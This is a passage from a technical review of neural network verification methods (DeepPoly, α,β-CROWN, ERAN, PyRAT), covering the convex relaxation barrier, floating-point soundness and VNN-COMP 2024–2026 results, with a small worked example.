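| 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% in 133 s | 97% in 400 s |

Urban and Miné describe DeepPoly as "generally even faster" than DeepZ, but here it was three to ten times slower. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and zonotopes exploit this better. The result at 0.2 shows that a smaller area at each ReLU doesn't guarantee a tighter bound at the end of the network. At 0.3, DeepPoly's extra proofs show that at least six percentage points of DeepZ's failures were false alarms.

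Running DeepPoly on graphics processors made it faster on large networks. Urban and Miné report that a version by Müller and colleagues was up to 170 times faster and handled networks with up to 967,000 neurons. The verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* still returns only "robust" or "possibly non-robust".

### The convex relaxation barrier

DeepZ and DeepPoly both replace each ReLU with a region that contains its triangle. An obvious improvement is to use the triangle itself and solve the resulting linear program exactly. Salman and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much this would help. They placed the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations in a common framework, then computed the best answer any method in the framework could give, in experiments that used more than 22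 years of processor time.

Salman and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty by comparing the verifiers with an attack that searches for misclassified inputs. An image is robust if the verifier succeeds and not robust if the attack succeeds. If both fail, its robustness is unknown. Solving the relaxed problem exactly did not significantly reduce this uncertainty, whether the networks had ordinary or robust training. They concluded that these methods face an "inherent barrier".

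The same barrier appears in this small example. The exact maximum of its triangle relaxation is 5.5, which DeepPoly already reaches, while the network's true maximum is 5. The gap arises because the triangles treat the ReLUs separately. Tighter bounds on the ReLUs' inputs can't close it, since the [−2, 2] ranges of x3, x4 and x8 are already exact.

One way past the barrier is to relax several ReLUs together. Over the whole input square, x5 + x6 never exceeds 2, but neither ReLU's triangle can express this because it concerns both. With that inequality added, the earlier bound becomes

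x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2
= x5 + 0.5·(x5 + x6) + 2
≤ 2 + 1 + 2
= 5.

This proves "at most 5.2" without splitting into cases. The k-ReLU framework applies the same idea to groups of k ReLUs, and kPoly combines it with DeepPoly. According to Urban and Miné, kPoly was more precise than both DeepPoly and RefineZono, a hybrid of zonotopes and exact methods. It took less than eight minutes on average on networks with up to 107,496 neurons. The groups have to stay small, though. Relaxing all the ReLUs in a network jointly would give the exact maximum, but finding that relaxation is as hard as the original problem.

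### ERAN and the return of splitting

Most of these methods are available in one program, *ERAN*, from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. It supports fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. It includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono, along with joint relaxations from the PRIMA system, so users can try a fast analysis first and a more precise one if that fails.

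The choice can affect soundness as well as speed. The SRI Lab says that ERAN is sound for floating-point arithmetic except for the linear and mixed-integer solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly call. Someone who switches from DeepPoly to RefineZono or RefinePoly to remove a false alarm may lose part of that guarantee.

Splitting is the other way past the barrier, and incomplete verifiers used it early on. Singh and colleagues wanted to prove that a network would still recognise one image of a 3 after small pixel changes and any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees. DeepPoly failed when they enclosed all the rotated images in one set of pixel intervals. They then divided the rotation range into 220 half-degree steps and computed each step's pixel intervals from 300 smaller pieces. DeepPoly proved the property for every step, and the whole analysis took about eight minutes.

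When a verifier splits the inputs, dividing the one with the largest coefficient in DeepPoly's final bound does not always tighten the result most. In the example, that bound is x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, so x1 has the larger coefficient. Halving the range of x1 and running DeepPoly on each half leaves the overall bound at 5.5, while halving the range of x2 lowers it to about 5.27. Halving the upper part of x2's range again brings every bound below 5.2.

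PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, combines abstract interpretation with this kind of splitting. It was one of the three verifiers that solved the whole ACAS Xu set in 2026. One of the heuristics it can use to choose which input to split is ReCIPH, which Urban co-authored.

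## Do the trade-offs between soundness, completeness and scale hold?

PyRAT combines abstract interpretation with splitting, which makes it hard to place in the review's division between complete and incomplete methods. Urban and Miné contrast the two groups on rounding errors, running time and false alarms, and later evidence has changed all three comparisons.

### Soundness on a real computer

Rounding affects both the verifier's own calculations and those of the network it checks. Verifiers usually handle their own rounding errors with outward rounding, which means rounding lower limits down and upper limits up whenever the computer can't represent them exactly. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 falls between two consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Outward rounding therefore gives 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the range [0, 2], which contains the true answer, 1. The range also contains 0, the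 answer an ordinary program gives after rounding 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

Miné's method, which DeepZ and DeepPoly use, widens the ranges further by adding the largest error that rounding could have caused after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, that error is normally at most 2⁻²⁴ of the result, plus a tiny constant for results near zero.

Complete methods often pass part of the work to a general-purpose solver whose rounding they don't control. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that on some Marabou queries that should have had counterexamples, the Gurobi solver could find that the constraints had no solution. Marabou would then treat that result as a proof.

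Tools that do account for rounding can still be wrong about the deployed network. If the sum above is reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, every step is exact and outward rounding gives the range [1, 1]. But if the deployed network adds the terms in the original order, it gets 0, which is outside that range. Hardware, software libraries and batch size can change the order.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like these as hidden switches in a digit-recognition network. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. They tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly. All eight missed a switch that reacted to numerical precision and the hardest of three switches that reacted to the order of addition. Four methods from ERAN caught a switch of medium difficulty that the others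 missed, possibly because their ranges are wider. Szász and colleagues attributed this to luck, since they had proved that neither outward rounding nor Miné's widening covers every order.

These attacks require someone who controls the network's weights and knows how it will run, and the hardest switch never came on in the eight environments they tried. They also proved that interval analysis is sound if the deployed network always adds in a fixed order and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules. Avionics engineers face a similar problem, because under their standard a proof about source code doesn't carry over to the compiled program unless the compilation process is certified too.

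The danger looks small for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has been formally proved correct. It bounds how fast a network's outputs can change, and certifies an image if the bound shows that no change within the allowed distance could alter the predicted class. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about 0.000002 or less, and a search of the test images at the standard distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

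Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers caused large rounding errors, which made at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates false. A similar change to a network for colour photographs made at least 7.9% of its certificates false.

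Accounting for these rounding errors can greatly reduce the number of images a tool certifies. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN's graphics-processor version of DeepPoly lost any certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format, ERAN certified almost nothing on four of five networks. Even when Murray counted ERAN's rounding errors more generously, the share of colour photographs that ERAN both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, while the share for Murray's certifier fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The comparison favours Murray's tool because the networks were trained with a method designed for the kind of bound it uses.

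The contrast in the review still describes most of the field. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout. PyRAT is an exception. Its developers claim floating-point soundness, and they describe it as complete for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 they limited the soundness claim to CPUs, although their competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU.

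Another option is to verify the C code that runs the network, much as Astrée does for control software. This can expose errors that don't appear in real arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, yet its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises slightly above 15. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, found that current software verifiers can't yet do this reliably. On 912 test programs, eight verifiers gave the correct verdict 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer.

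### Errors in the competition

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published results both with no tolerance for rounding and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. But a tolerance can make a true property look false. In the example network, x11 never exceeds 5 on the input square, but it reaches 5.000001 just outside the square, when x1 is 1.0000005 and x2 is 1. A judge who accepted that input as a counterexample would also have to accept the proof that the property holds.

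Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that reported the property as proved loses 150 points, while a correct answer earns 10. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the input still gets its points, but no other tool loses any.

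Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The total includes missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs.

It may also leave some out, because the organisers normally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. The competition credited it with 204 proved properties and recorded only two incorrect results. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound.

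In the long term, the organisers want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Marabou can already produce such proofs. This requirement would expose faulty reasoning even when nobody finds a counterexample. A proof in real arithmetic would still not account for rounding errors in the deployed network.

### What makes verification slow

Urban and Miné write that complete methods generally "do not scale" to large networks, but in several results they review, performance depended more on other factors than on network size. MIPVerify's running time depended strongly on the number of unstable ReLUs and much less on the total number. Image stars, which represent sets of images, worked on the large image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, where the size of the input set mattered more than the size of the network. Libra took about three hours on a network with 1,280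 hidden neurons when it analysed only a fraction of the possible inputs. It could take days on a network with 20 hidden neurons when it analysed all of them, even though Urban and Miné class it as an incomplete method.

Restricting the inputs of the example network can remove all its unstable ReLUs. If x1 ranges only from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.5, every ReLU is active, so a complete verifier has nothing to split. Even plain intervals give an upper limit of 4.4 for x11, which proves that x11 is at most 4.5 on these inputs, though this is false on the full square.

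A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The best complete verifiers have also improved a lot since the review. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, begins with CROWN, a method that bounds a network with linear formulas much as DeepPoly does. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, the formula y ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound, whereas DeepPoly has only two lower formulas to choose from. This is still limited by Planet's triangles, so it can't lower the bound of 5.5 in the example.

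If the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and uses each case's condition to tighten its bounds. Suppose it needs an upper limit on 2·x1 + x2 in the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The input ranges alone give 3. Since x1 + x2 is never positive there, subtracting it never lowers the total. This leaves x1, which is at most 1, so the upper limit falls to 1. The β in the name stands for the multiplier on the subtracted expression, which is 1 here. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many cases at once.

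The 2026 results show what the whole combination can do:

| Place | Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple uses CROWN and the adjustable slopes, then stops without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting because SuperSimple has results on 17 benchmarks, against 24 for α,β-CROWN, and ran without a graphics processor. The α,β-CROWN team also supplied three image benchmarks after removing properties that CROWN-style bounds could easily prove.

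Vibecheck shows that a competitive verifier can now be built in two months. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bak also wrote nnenum, which came eleventh in the competition. Marabou and ERAN, which feature prominently in the review, did not enter.

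α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track. Of these queries, 400 concerned image classifiers with between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. Even if all its failures had been among those 400, it would have settled 191 of them. The review's figure of several hours for hundreds or thousands of neurons no longer describes the best complete methods.

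Hard cases remain, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 queries timed out. Those timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing time. For small changes to the pixels of colour photographs, widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.58% to 14.33%. For networks trained for changes four times as large, only about 1.3% of queries timed out, whether the network was wide or not. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than its width or the size of the input set.

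### Complete if given enough time

The leading tools also combine complete and incomplete methods. α,β-CROWN computes incomplete bounds, and the search around them makes it complete on ReLU networks. A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, so the search must end. Smooth activation functions have no such patterns, so this argument doesn't guarantee an answer for them, though splitting still tightens the bounds.

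RefineZono, which Urban and Miné list under complete methods, reaches completeness in another way. It bounds the neurons in the first few layers with MILP, which is precise but slow. For the next layers it uses linear programs with Planet's triangles, and for the rest it uses only zonotopes. If the final bound is too loose, it passes all the bounds it has found to a MILP solver, which determines exactly whether the property holds. Without this last step, RefineZono would be incomplete. On a digit network with 150 neurons, it was faster than MIPVerify. On one hard ACAS Xu property, it first divided the inputs into 6,300 regions and finished more than four times faster than Neurify.

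In practice, every complete verifier also has a time limit. The developers of NeVer2, an entrant in 2024, point out in the report by Brix and colleagues that a timeout turns their complete algorithm into an incomplete one. An engineer who gets no answer from α,β-CROWN after 1,000 seconds knows no more about the property than one who gets "unknown" from SuperSimple. But more time might help α,β-CROWN reach an answer, whereas it would not change SuperSimple's result.

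Some methods don't fit the category in which the review places them. Bastani and colleagues' method is listed as complete, but it can only find counterexamples, not prove that none exist. It looks for the nearest misclassified input only in the region where every ReLU keeps the state it has at the starting point. The network is linear in that region, which makes the search fast. In the example, a search that starts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.2 covers only inputs where x11 = 2·x1 + 1, which is at most 3. It would find no violation of "at most 4.5", even though (1, 1) is one.

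Urban and Miné also place DeepPoly under abstract interpretation but CROWN among the other incomplete methods, as a generalisation of the earlier Fast-Lin algorithm. Szász and colleagues group the two together because both build linear formulas for a network's outputs and then evaluate them over the input ranges. The review's separation reflects the methods' origins more than how they work. It also makes it harder to see that closely related methods can treat rounding differently. DeepPoly uses Miné's method for rounding, while Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume real arithmetic.

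### From single images to whole systems

Most of these proofs concern local robustness. Certifying every image in a test set proves nothing about images outside the certified neighbourhoods. Urban and Miné argue that global properties would suit safety-critical uses better, and that verifiers should also cover unexpected inputs, such as those from a faulty sensor. Libra, an early step in this direction, checks whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's race, can ever change a network's decision.

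The 2026 competition included several problems of this kind. In the cersyve benchmark, which was also in the 2025 competition, a network acts as a safety certificate for a control system by marking certain states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof covers the entire bounded state space, which is feasible partly because the systems have only two to six state variables. The benchmark contributed 12 of the 3,373 queries.

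Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, requires proofs that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable throughout a region of states. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's physics, so a proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Other global properties compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. To prove that an output never falls when an input rises, for example, a verifier must consider two inputs at once. The competition's original property format could not express this directly, so benchmark designers had to build the comparison into the network itself. That format's replacement, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one property, and the 2026 extended track included two new ACAS Xu benchmarks available only in the new format. PyRAT's developers adapted its zonotopes to track relations between the inputs and networks in such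 properties.
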